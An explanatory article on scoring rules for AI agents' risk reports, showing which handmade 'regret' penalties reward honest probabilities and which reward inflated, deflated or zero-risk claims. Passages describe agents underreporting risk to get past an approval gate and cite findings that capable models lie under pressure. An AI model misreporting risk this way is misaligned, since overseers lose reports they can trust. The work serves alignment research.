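# Do handmade regret signals reward an AI agent for reporting risk honestly?

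## What a risk report is and what it means to reward an honest one

A risk report is the probability that an AI agent gives for a bad outcome before it acts. The agents here are large language models that use tools to run commands, change code and operate databases. Often nobody watches each step, so the people responsible for them want a warning before something breaks. Asking the agent for a probability is an easy way to get that warning. A natural next step is to compare the probability with what happened, turn the mismatch into a penalty, and feed the penalty back to the agent so that later reports improve. A developer who writes the penalty formula by hand may well call its output "regret".

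Such a formula can reward the agent for stating what it believes, but it can also unintentionally reward a figure that is too high or too low. Weather forecasters met the same problem long ago, and the theory of proper scoring rules that developed around it applies to AI agents with little change. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back to a 1952 paper by Good.

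### The loop

Suppose an agent is about to run a database migration, a change to the structure of a live database, and believes there is a 10% chance of doing harm, such as losing customer records. It states a probability of harm, which is its risk report. A gate compares the report with a threshold, say 20%. If the report is below the threshold, the migration runs; otherwise the gate blocks it or passes it to a person. (Some systems have no gate, and the agent decides for itself.) If the migration runs, a log records the outcome a day later, as 1 for harm or 0 for no harm. A formula then turns the report and the outcome into a single number, the regret signal, which goes back to the agent.

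Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and how long to wait for it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, built most of this loop for a small language model doing simulated household and shopping tasks. At every step the agent writes an action and, on the next line, its confidence that the entire attempt will succeed, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Hathidara had the agent predict the final result rather than whether the next step is correct because long tasks allow many valid routes, so "the correct step" has no clear meaning. When the attempt ends, its success or failure becomes the label for every step in it.

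Like Hathidara, most researchers in this area ask for confidence, a stated probability of success. Where the bad outcome is simply failure, the risk report is 1 minus the confidence, so an agent that is 90% confident is reporting a risk of 0.10, and overconfidence is the same as understating risk. Hathidara codes success as 1, so the outcome must also be reversed to code harm as 1. The conversion doesn't work when harm and failure are different outcomes. For example, a migration can finish and pass every test but still delete a column that somebody needed.

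### Where the number goes

The agent can receive the regret signal as a reward during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Hathidara uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. The reward for each step depends partly on how close the agent's stated confidence was to the result. After training on live household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and observed success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but this result comes from a single training run for each version of the reward.

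The signal can also reach the agent as text, in the prompt or in a memory file that the agent reads before its next report. The weights stay the same, so any effect depends on how the model uses the information. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news day by day while agents forecast 330 events and revised their forecasts. In one experiment, every model started from the same poor set of forecasts and was told, as questions resolved, that its scores were negative, which is worse than making no forecast. Three of the five models improved by similar amounts, one improved less and one barely improved, but none had reached zero by the end. These models had reached positive scores with the same supporting software when they started from their own forecasts, so the low scores are better explained by anchoring to the forecasts they were given than by lack of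 ability.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for trading agents that work behind a risk gate and remember its feedback. The share of decisions that triggered the gate or broke a risk limit fell from 100% in the first quarter of a 52-week run to 77% in the last quarter. The calibration gap also fell, from 0.785 to 0.527 for one model and from 0.777 to 0.404 for the other. These figures compare early weeks with late ones, so a change in the market could account for part of the decline.

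Alternatively, the number may never reach the agent. Code can collect past reports and outcomes, work out how far off the reports tend to be, and adjust later ones before anyone uses them. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), for example, language models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its average squared error was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving the overall completion rate every time. Platt scaling, which passes each raw forecast through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the error to 0.148 without the model learning anything. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) extends the approach by fitting a function that maps the record of an agent's whole run, including the probabilities of the words it produced, to a corrected confidence.

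Only reward and text can give the agent an incentive. Correcting its report in code may make the final number far more useful, but the agent still gains or loses nothing from what it reported. An agent could in principle skew its reports to offset a correction it knew about, but it would have to learn of the correction through training or text.

### Beliefs, reports and penalties

The believed risk, p, is the probability that the agent actually assigns to the bad outcome, given the information it has. The risk report is r, and the outcome is Y. In the migration example, p is 0.10, so a report of 0.10 is honest, 0.30 is inflated, and 0.02 is deflated.

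Two penalties are common. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, (r − Y)². The log penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave the actual outcome, which is −ln r if there was harm and −ln(1 − r) if there was not. The log penalty grows without limit as a wrong report approaches certainty, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

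Before the migration runs, the agent does not know which penalty it will get, but it can work out the average it expects, weighting the harm case by p and the no-harm case by 1 − p. A penalty is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a lower expected penalty than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery define the same property for rewards, with the highest expected score in place of the lowest penalty, and say that a forecaster then has no incentive to quote anything but "her true belief". Both the Brier and the log penalty are strictly proper. For the migration they come out as follows (own calculation, p = 0.10):

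| Report | Brier penalty if no harm | Brier penalty if harm | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (deflated) | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0964 | 0.409 |
| 0.10 (honest) | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 (inflated) | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.1300 | 0.441 |

The honest report has the smaller penalty in both expected columns, but not in every migration. If the agent's belief is right, the deflated report gets the smaller penalty in nine migrations out of ten, but its penalty in the tenth outweighs that advantage. A single outcome is therefore almost no evidence of whether a report was honest. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly notes that a calibrated forecast of 0.7 is right only in aggregate, and that about 30% of such events should fail to happen.

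All this assumes that the agent tries to minimise its average penalty. An agent that is especially averse to rare, large penalties might do better by its own standards with a different report. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* treats the general problem and concludes that a proper rule recovers someone's belief only if we know their attitude to uncertainty.

### What "regret" can mean

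Handmade formulas usually use "regret" to mean the gap between prediction and outcome. If the agent reports a risk of 0.10 and harm follows, the regret is 0.90, or 0.81 if the formula squares the gap. Squaring matters because the squared gap is the Brier penalty, which is strictly proper, while Hathidara lists the absolute gap as improper.

In decision theory, regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the action that would have been best in hindsight. Suppose that a harmful migration takes 100 hours to repair, and that a human review takes 2 hours and would catch the problem. Running the harmful migration then has a regret of 98 hours, and sending a harmless one to review has a regret of 2 hours. The risk report affects regret only through the action it leads to. *Asymmetric Regret Calibration*, the design for an experiment that its developers have not yet run, contains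 a working formula of this kind. A software proxy either approves work on a person's behalf or escalates it, and total regret is the number of false escalations plus three times the number of false approvals. According to the design page, the factor of three is a guess.

In the theory of scoring rules, a report's regret is the amount by which its expected penalty exceeds that of the honest report. In the table above, inflating the report to 0.30 raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.13, so its regret is 0.04. Gneiting and Raftery call this quantity a divergence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to search for evidence and forecast events, uses the term "forecasting regret" but measures it against the best forecast that the available evidence would support. No log can contain regret relative to the honest report, because it depends on p, which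 nobody records.

The squared gap is still closely related to the scoring-rule regret. The expected penalty of 0.09 for an honest report comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, p(1 − p), which no report can remove. The rest of the expected Brier penalty is the scoring-rule regret, (r − p)². A developer who calls the squared gap "regret" is using the word loosely. But an agent that minimises the expected squared gap also minimises regret in the strict sense, which is not guaranteed for other handmade gaps.

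### Calibration and discrimination

A log of many reports and outcomes makes it possible to check the agent's calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the agent is well calibrated, about one in ten of the migrations it rated at 10% should cause harm. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the difference in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the differences. The formula in Sahoo (2026), *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, weights each bin by the number of forecasts it holds. The analyst chooses the bins. Hathidara uses ten of equal width, whereas Sahoo gives every bin an equal number of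 forecasts so that none is nearly empty.

Discrimination, a separate quality, is how well the reports rank harmful cases above harmless ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case got a higher risk report than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose that 200 migrations produce 20 cases of harm, 2 among the 100 small migrations and 18 among the 100 large ones. Agent A reports 0.10 every time. Agent B reports 0.20 for small migrations and 0.50 for large ones (own calculation):

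| | ECE | AUROC | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| Agent B, with code changing 0.20 to 0.02 and 0.50 to 0.18 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.084 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which migrations to hold back. Agent B exaggerates the risk badly but can tell which migrations are dangerous. Once code has corrected the levels of B's reports, they beat A's on every measure where the two differ. The correction doesn't change AUROC because it keeps the reports in the same order. *LProp* (2026) relies on this fact when it compares ways of predicting agent failures. It fits a two-parameter curve with a positive slope to each method's raw scores, which puts them all on a common probability scale without changing the rankings.

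The same fact limits what some experiments can show. Hathidara trained the shopping agent with six calibration rewards and measured AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with the improper absolute gap (0.839) close behind the Brier reward (0.864). This comparison cannot show whether the improper reward pushed the risk reports up or down, because an agent that halved all its reports would have the same AUROC. The similar scores are therefore not evidence that properness makes no difference in practice.

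### Honest and accurate

For the purpose of incentives, a report is honest if it matches the agent's own belief, even if that belief is wrong. If the agent believes the risk is 10% but such migrations go wrong 30% of the time, its report of 0.10 is honest but badly calibrated. Reporting 0.30 to look careful would be dishonest, even though that number happens to be well calibrated.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a weather forecast's consistency, which is how well it matches the forecaster's judgement, from its quality, which is how well it matches the weather. He treats the forecast's benefit to its users as a third, separate matter. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, draw a similar distinction between honesty and accuracy in language models. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and take a consistent answer as its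 belief. Then they ask about the same fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and compare its answer with that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). More capable models can therefore have more accurate beliefs about risk without being more willing to state them.

A version of the MASK test for risk reports seems feasible. Researchers would ask the agent for the risk once when the answer has no consequences, and again when a high number would stop it from finishing its task. The difficulty is that a model's belief about a probability is less stable than its belief about a fact. In the cancer-trial forecasts, repeated runs moved a typical forecast by only about 2 percentage points, but for 21% of the trials in a repeated subset, DeepSeek's answer jumped between 0 and 100 from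 one run to the next. It is hard to say what risk DeepSeek believed there was in those cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and describes honesty as operationally undefined wherever researchers have no insight into what a model believes to be true.

Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the agent's beliefs out of their definitions. They split forecasting regret into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap comes from evidence the agent failed to find. The reporting gap is the distance between the agent's forecast and the best forecast supported by the evidence it did find. An agent that sincerely misreads its evidence therefore has a reporting gap even though it hasn't lied.

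Training rewards also depend only on the report and the outcome, not on the agent's belief p. The earlier agent, which believes 10% when the true rate is 30%, expects an average Brier penalty of 0.09 from an honest report. Its actual average penalty is 0.25, and reporting 0.30 would lower that to 0.21 (own calculation). Training on real outcomes therefore pushes the report towards 0.30, though the agent's belief may not change with it. Saying that a formula rewards honesty means only that, by the agent's own beliefs when it reports, no other number has a lower expected penalty than the honest one.

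## How to test a formula for honesty

Anyone can check this property from the formula alone, without running an agent. Harm either happens or it doesn't, so a formula that scores one report against one outcome is really a pair of functions. Call the penalty after harm H(r) and the penalty after no harm N(r). The test then goes as follows:

1. Write out H(r) and N(r).
2. Average them, using the believed risk as the weight: E(r) = p·H(r) + (1 − p)·N(r).
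3. For every p from 0 to 1, find the report that makes E(r) smallest.
4. Compare that report with p.

The formula is proper if p is always among the best reports, and strictly proper if no other report ever ties with it. If the best report is above p, the formula rewards inflating the report at that belief, and if it is below p, the formula rewards deflating it. The test assumes that the signal is a penalty, so a reward needs its sign changed first.

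### The Brier and log penalties

For the Brier penalty, H(r) = (1 − r)² and N(r) = r². Averaging them gives the two parts already met, the scoring-rule regret and the uncertainty that no report can remove:

E(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The regret is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier penalty is strictly proper.

The log penalty needs a little calculus. Here H(r) = −ln r and N(r) = −ln(1 − r), so

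E(r) = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

and its slope is

−p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (r − p) / (r(1 − r)).

The denominator is positive for any report between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative below p and positive above it. The expected penalty therefore falls until the report reaches p and rises afterwards. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues train language models on a reward of this kind in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) and give much the same proof. They set the slope to zero, find that r = p is the only solution, and use the second derivative to confirm that it is the best report and not the worst.

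### Formulas that resist algebra

Handmade formulas often contain caps, bonuses and if-statements, which make the algebra awkward. A computer can do the same test on a grid. It computes E(r) for every pair of p and r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, then finds the report r with the smallest E(r) for each p. It doesn't need to simulate any migrations, because the average over two outcomes can be calculated exactly.

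Suppose a developer starts from the Brier penalty and adds 0.5 whenever harm follows a report below 0.20, to discourage missed warnings. The grid gives these results (own calculation):

| Believed risk | Expected penalty if honest | Best report | Expected penalty of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.30 | 0.210 |

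The extra charge makes 0.20 the best report for every belief on the grid from 0.05 to 0.19. The agent that believes its migration has a 10% chance of harm therefore does best by reporting 20%. A developer who had tried only beliefs of 2% and 30% would have passed the formula, so the test has to cover every p.

The grid should match the numbers the agent can write. Hathidara's agent, for example, writes whole percentages, so it cannot state a risk of 0.4%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that under a proper rule, an agent choosing from a fixed list of values still does best by reporting one of the two values on either side of its belief. It isn't always the nearer one. An agent that believes the risk is 0.4% and must report a whole percentage should report 0% under the Brier penalty but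 1% under the log penalty, which is infinite if the agent reports 0% and the harm occurs (own calculation). Coarser scales are more of a problem for rare harms. Bani-Harouni and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 10, so an agent that believes the risk is 1% has to choose between reporting no risk and reporting 10%.

### The slope condition

Smooth formulas allow a shortcut. Suppose the agent considers raising its report slightly above r. If harm happens, the higher report reduces its penalty at a rate of −H′(r), where the prime marks a slope. If harm doesn't happen, the higher report increases its penalty at a rate of N′(r). An agent with belief p expects a reduction of p × −H′(r) and an increase of (1 − p) × N′(r), so it gains by raising the report until the two are equal. At that point, N′(r) divided by −H′(r) equals p/(1 − p), the odds of harm as the agent sees them.

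The agent should stop at r = p whatever its belief is. For that to happen, the ratio at each report must equal the odds that the report itself expresses:

N′(r) / −H′(r) = r / (1 − r).

A report of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, so at that report the harm penalty must fall nine times as fast as the no-harm penalty rises. Both formulas meet this condition, since the harm penalty falls at a rate of 1.8 while the no-harm penalty rises at 0.2 under the Brier score, and the corresponding rates under the log score are 10 and 1.11.

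Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, derived the necessary and sufficient condition for two possible answers. They were working on school tests in which students state how likely they think each answer is. Schervish generalised the result in 1989, and Tan and colleagues restate it for language models that report confidence. In terms of risk reports and penalties, their version is

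N′(r)/r = −H′(r)/(1 − r) = w(r), where w(r) is never negative.

(Their theorem also requires a right answer to pay at least as much as a wrong one. That part is there to stop a model from failing on purpose, and honesty about a fixed risk doesn't need it.)

The function w(r) is a weight, and it makes the proof short. Putting the condition into the slope of the expected penalty gives

E′(r) = p·H′(r) + (1 − p)·N′(r) = (r − p)·w(r).

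Where w(r) is positive, this slope is negative below p and positive above it, as with the log penalty. Where w(r) is zero over a range of reports, every report in that range has the same expected penalty, so the formula may still be proper but cannot be strictly proper. Because w(r) is never negative, the harm penalty can never rise as the report rises, and the no-harm penalty can never fall. A formula that breaks either rule can be rejected quickly.

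As Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, point out, the condition also means that either penalty determines the other, apart from a constant. This is useful for design. Suppose a developer wants a false alarm to cost exactly the reported risk, so N(r) = r. The slope N′(r) is 1, so w(r) = 1/r, and H′(r) has to be −(1 − r)/r. Integrating, and setting the penalty to zero for a report of 1 when harm happens, gives

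H(r) = r − 1 − ln r.

The expected penalty for the migration is then r − 0.1 − 0.1 ln r, which is smallest at r = 0.10 (own derivation). Tan and colleagues test the same rule, apart from a constant, under the name Brier-log hybrid, but they write it for confidence instead of risk.

Adding a constant to a penalty doesn't change its slope, so a developer can add different constants to the harm and no-harm penalties and keep the formula proper, provided the agent cannot influence the outcome. The developer can also multiply both penalties by the same positive factor. Multiplying only one of them changes the ratio of the slopes, so the formula is no longer proper.

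Checking only the slopes misses jumps. The formula with the extra charge of 0.5 has the same slopes as the Brier penalty at every report except 0.20, where it has no slope. A second characterisation, due to Savage in 1971, catches the problem. It uses the curve of the honest report's expected penalty plotted against p. According to Savage's theorem, as Reid and Williamson state it, a penalty is proper only if this curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like an arch, and if the expected penalty of each fixed report r is a straight line that touches the curve at p = r. For the Brier penalty, the curve is p(1 − p), an arch that peaks at 0.25. With the extra charge, the curve drops suddenly from 0.26 to 0.16 at p = 0.20, so it is not concave and the penalty is not proper.

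Gneiting and Raftery prove a version of Savage's theorem that doesn't require smoothness and covers forecasts of any kind, not only yes-or-no events. Their curve bends upwards because they work with rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general characterisation for a finite number of outcomes to McCarthy in 1956, before Savage's work. For a single risk report, the practical advice is to check the slopes where the formula is smooth and to run the grid if it has any jumps.

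### How strong the incentive is at low risk

Under a proper penalty, an honest report has the lowest expected penalty, but propriety doesn't determine how much the agent loses by reporting something else. That depends on the weight w(r). For the Brier penalty, the weight is 2 everywhere. For the log penalty, it is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 at a report of 0.50 and about 101 at 0.01.

The difference matters because most actions that an agent takes are fairly safe. Consider a safer migration, with a believed risk of 1% (own calculation):

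| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty of the honest report, 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Excess from reporting 0.001 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| Excess from reporting 0.10 | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

Understating the risk tenfold adds less than 1% to the expected Brier penalty but about 25% to the expected log penalty. Overstating it tenfold adds a hundred times as much to the Brier penalty as understating it tenfold does, but only about five times as much to the log penalty. An agent trained on the Brier penalty therefore has an incentive to report low risks honestly, but a very weak one.

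How weak this incentive is depends on what else is in the reward. Suppose the agent also earns 1 point for each migration it completes. Under the Brier penalty, honestly reporting a risk of 0.01 instead of 0.001 is worth less than a 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of completing the migration. If the lower report makes approval even slightly more likely, the agent gains more by underreporting. Under the log penalty, the honest report is worth as much as a 1.4 percentage point increase.

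Multiplying the Brier penalty by about 170 would close the gap at this belief, but it would also multiply the penalty for every other report. An agent that believed 50% and reported 60% would then incur an extra penalty of about 1.7 on average, compared with 0.02 under the log penalty. Reid and Williamson show that any proper penalty (scaled so that a perfect forecast gets a penalty of zero) is a weighted average of the losses from decisions made at different thresholds. The gap arises because the Brier penalty weights all thresholds equally, so little of its weight falls near 1%.

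The log penalty has a smaller advantage if the aim is to learn from outcomes which report was better. Its size also swings much more with a single outcome, which partly cancels the stronger incentive. The average difference in penalty between reports of 0.01 and 0.001 would reach twice its standard error after about 2,000 migrations with the Brier penalty and about 1,100 with the log penalty (own calculation). Those migrations would include only ten to twenty cases of harm, and learning is slow under any proper penalty because harm is so rare.

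A developer can also choose a weight that penalizes understatement more than overstatement. Tan and colleagues measure the expected reward that a model loses by stating the wrong confidence, and use it to order proper rules from those that penalize overconfidence less to those that penalize underconfidence less. The Brier-log hybrid is at the second end. For the agent that believes 10%, reporting 5% adds 0.019 to its expected penalty under the hybrid, while reporting 15% adds 0.009. The Brier penalty adds 0.0025 in both cases (own calculation). The honest report is still best under either rule, so the hybrid doesn't reward exaggeration. The asymmetry matters for an agent that can't judge its own belief precisely and has to err on one side.

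### What clipping costs

The log penalty is infinite if harm follows a report of 0, and training cannot use an infinite number. The usual remedy is to clip the report before scoring it, raising anything below a small floor to the floor and lowering anything above 1 minus the floor to that value. Tan and colleagues trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in Shuford and colleagues' paper. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a floor of 0.001, which limits the penalty to 6.9.

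All reports below the floor now have the same expected penalty, so an agent that puts the risk at one in a million and an agent that puts it at one in two thousand have no reason to report different numbers. The clipped rule is still proper, because an honest report is always among the best, but it is no longer strictly proper. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it minor when the floor is small enough.

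Whether it is minor depends on the risks that matter. Clipping also puts a price on claiming that there is no risk at all. The table shows what an agent that believes 1% loses on average by reporting 0 (own calculation):

| Floor | Largest possible penalty | Excess from reporting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | infinite |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0 |

With a floor of 0.01, this agent can call the migration perfectly safe and lose nothing. The floor should therefore be well below the smallest risk anyone wants reported. The input scale can also set a floor. Tan and colleagues convert whole numbers from 0 to 100 into probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the lowest of which is about 0.005.

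A developer should clip the report, not the penalty. Suppose the developer instead caps the log penalty at 3. The agent with the original migration, which believes the risk is 10%, expects a penalty of 0.325 if it reports honestly. If it reports 0, it gets a penalty of 3 when harm happens and none otherwise, which averages 0.300. The cap therefore rewards a false claim of zero risk for every belief above zero up to about 12% (own calculation). The slope condition shows why: the harm penalty is flat once it reaches the cap, while the no-harm penalty keeps falling as the report falls.

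Clipping is easy to get wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues write that they clip confidence at both ends, but their printed formula clips only the low end. It therefore still gives an infinite penalty to a wrong answer with full confidence, which clipping is meant to prevent. Anyone who copies a published formula should run it through the grid, including reports of exactly 0 and 1.

### Risk stated as an amount of loss

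So far the report has been a probability. A developer might instead ask the agent how much damage it expects, in hours of repair or lost records. The agent then has to reduce a range of possible losses to one number. The penalty determines which number is best for the agent to report.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, matches loss functions to the statistics they reward forecasters for reporting. Squared error is smallest on average when the forecaster reports the mean, and absolute error when the forecaster reports the median. For a quantile, such as the loss that will not be exceeded in 95% of cases, the matching function is the pinball loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low at different rates.

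Suppose a database migration has a 1% chance of needing 100 hours of repair and a 99% chance of needing none. Its mean loss is 1 hour and its median loss is 0. Under squared error, the agent does best by reporting 1. Under absolute error, it does best by reporting 0, with an expected penalty of 1 compared with 1.98 for reporting 1 (own calculation). Both answers are honest in that each correctly states a feature of what the agent believes. But a person who reads "0 hours" is unlikely to guess that one such migration in a hundred needs days of repair. The 95% quantile is also 0, and only quantiles above 99% show the loss.

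The same result explains why squaring the gap between report and outcome works for probabilities. The probability of harm is the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome, and an agent minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the mean. If the penalty is the absolute gap instead, the agent does best by reporting the median, which is 0 for any risk below one half.

Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly a mismatch can mislead. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process behind the prices and always gives the true mean. The "optimist" always says 5 and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. Squared error ranks the statistician first, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Absolute error ranks the pessimist first, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician. Dividing the error by the forecast puts the optimist first.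 Dividing it by the actual value, which gives the percentage error that many businesses use, favours severe underforecasts. This percentage error would also be undefined for any migration that needed no repair, because the actual repair time would be zero.

Gneiting advises telling the forecaster either the penalty or the exact quantity wanted, and making sure that the two match. A prompt that asks "how risky is this?" and then scores the answer with whatever error measure is at hand fails this test, because it doesn't define which answer would be honest. Some quantities have no matching penalty. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which is popular in finance and sounds like what a cautious operator would want. Gneiting proves that no penalty comparing a single reported figure with the actual loss can make the true value of this measure the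 uniquely best report.

Even the mean has drawbacks as a warning. An expected loss of 1 hour describes both a 1% chance of losing 100 hours and the certainty of losing 1, and most operators would treat those very differently. The incentive to report honestly is also weak, as it is for small probabilities. In the 1% case, reporting 0 instead of 1 raises the expected squared error only from 99 to 100. Asking for both the probability of harm and the average loss if harm occurs would address the first problem. The Brier or log penalty can score the probability after every migration, and squared error can score the size of the loss after the harmful ones. The honest answers are then 1% and 100 hours (own derivation). But the size estimate would be scored only about once in a hundred migrations, so an agent could be badly wrong about it for a long time before anyone noticed.

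## Which single-outcome formulas inflate risk and which deflate it

Most handmade regret signals score one report against one outcome, so the test applies to them directly. They fail in different ways. A penalty that grows linearly with the error pushes every report to 0 or 1, so the report no longer conveys the agent's estimate. A squared penalty with extra weights or bonuses shifts the report by a calculable and often reversible amount. Several of these formulas come from published work on calibrating language models, and some reward the overconfidence their designers wanted to prevent.

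### Straight-line penalties

The simplest regret signal is the absolute gap between report and outcome. It gives H(r) = 1 − r and N(r) = r, so

E(r) = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

This expected penalty is a straight line in r. The line rises when p is below 0.5, so the best report is 0, and falls when p is above 0.5, so the best report is 1. At exactly 0.5, every report has the same expected penalty. The agent that believes its migration has a 10% chance of harm expects a penalty of 0.18 if it reports 10%, and 0.10 if it reports no risk. Most serious harms have a probability well below one half, so the absolute gap rewards an agent for reporting zero risk for nearly all of them.

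Sahoo, who studied how rewards for flattery affect calibration, suggests this formula as a cure for overconfidence but did not train a model on it. It penalizes the gap between the probability that a model gives its chosen answer and the outcome, which is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it was not. As Sahoo points out, the penalty vanishes when confidence matches correctness, but the model has to set its confidence before the answer is graded. The base model in Sahoo's experiment answered 56% of the test questions correctly. A model that estimated its chance of being correct on some question at 56% would minimize its expected penalty by claiming 100% (own derivation).

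Removing the absolute value makes the incentive worse. A developer might define regret as the outcome minus the report, so that a missed harm produces a large positive number. The expected value is then p − r, which falls as the report rises, so the best report is always 1, whatever the agent believes. If the developer subtracts in the other order, the expected value is r − p and the best report is always 0. An honest agent averages exactly zero under either version, so the signed gap looks reasonable in a summary of past reports, but an agent that tries to minimize it will push it below zero. Counting only the positive part of the outcome minus the report still encourages inflated reports, because it penalizes underestimates but not overestimates, and a report of 1 therefore never receives a penalty.

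A reward proportional to confidence has the same flaw in a less obvious form. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to check whether a source document supports a claim. The model gives a yes-or-no verdict along with its evidence, reasoning and confidence. Most of the reward depends on the evidence and reasoning, but one term adds 0.15 times the confidence if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence if it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues call the subtraction an overconfidence penalty.

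Let q be the model's chance of being right. Each unit of confidence then earns, on average,

0.15q − 0.10(1 − q) = 0.25q − 0.10,

which is positive as soon as q passes 0.4. Above that point the best confidence is 100%, and below it the best confidence is 0. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that picks the likelier one always has at least a 50% chance of being right. It therefore always does best by claiming full confidence, even when the verdict is little better than a coin toss (own derivation). The term is small, since a good response earns about 1.13 in total, but it never pays for doubt. An agent scored this way on its migration, which it thinks is 90% likely to go well, would report no risk.

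Changing the sizes of the bonus and the penalty only moves the point at which the report jumps. Under the slope condition, the ratio N′(r) / −H′(r) has to equal the odds r/(1 − r) at every report. For a straight-line penalty, the ratio is the same at every report. It is 1 for the absolute gap and 1.5 for the reward of Yuan and colleagues. The agent reports the top of the scale if its odds of harm are above that ratio and the bottom if they are below it. A developer could raise the penalty for a confident mistake from 0.10 to 1.35, nine times the bonus, which would move the jump to a risk of 10%. The reports would then show only whether the agent put the risk above or below 10%.

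Squaring the gap repairs all of these formulas. It can even preserve the original stakes. Writing c for confidence, suppose the reward is

0.15 − 0.10(1 − c)² for a right verdict and −0.10c² for a wrong one.

A fully confident verdict still earns 0.15 if it is right and loses 0.10 if it is wrong, but the expected reward is now highest at c = q (own derivation). A right verdict stated with no confidence now earns 0.05 instead of nothing, though that constant doesn't affect which confidence maximizes the expected reward.

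### Squared penalties with unequal weights

Squaring the gap isn't enough if harm and no harm carry different weights. Missed warnings usually cost more than false alarms, so a developer may want to multiply the penalty by some weight w whenever the agent underestimated the risk. With a yes-or-no outcome, any report below 1 is an underestimate if harm happens, and any report above 0 is an overestimate if it doesn't. A weight on underestimates is therefore just a weight on harm:

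H(r) = w(1 − r)² and N(r) = r².

Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = w × p/(1 − p).

The best report multiplies the odds of harm by w. The agent with the migration believes the odds are 1 to 9. A weight of 3 makes them 3 to 9, so its best report is 0.25. The agent expects a penalty of 0.225 for that report and 0.252 for the honest report of 0.1. A weight of 10 would raise the best report to 0.53. If a developer who wanted fewer false alarms put the weight of 3 on overestimates instead, the odds would fall to 1 to 27 and the best report would be 0.036.

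This does less damage than a straight-line penalty. The reports stay in the right order, and code can recover the belief from the report:

p = r / (r + w(1 − r)).

With w = 3, a report of 0.25 converts back to 0.10. But the conversion assumes that training has moved the agent's report all the way to the value the formula rewards most. If training has only moved the report from 0.10 to 0.15, the conversion turns 0.15 into 0.056, which is further from the agent's belief of 0.10, in terms of odds, than 0.15 is. Fixing the formula is therefore safer than converting the reports.

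Putting the same weight on both outcomes, as the slope condition requires, fixes this. The developer can then move the asymmetry from the formula to the gate. Blocking at 20% or above when reports are inflated by a weight of 3 stops the same migrations as blocking at 7.7% or above when reports are honest (own calculation). An advantage of honest reports is that anyone who looks at them sees the actual risk. A developer who wants to penalize understatement more heavily can also use a proper rule that does this, such as the Brier-log hybrid.

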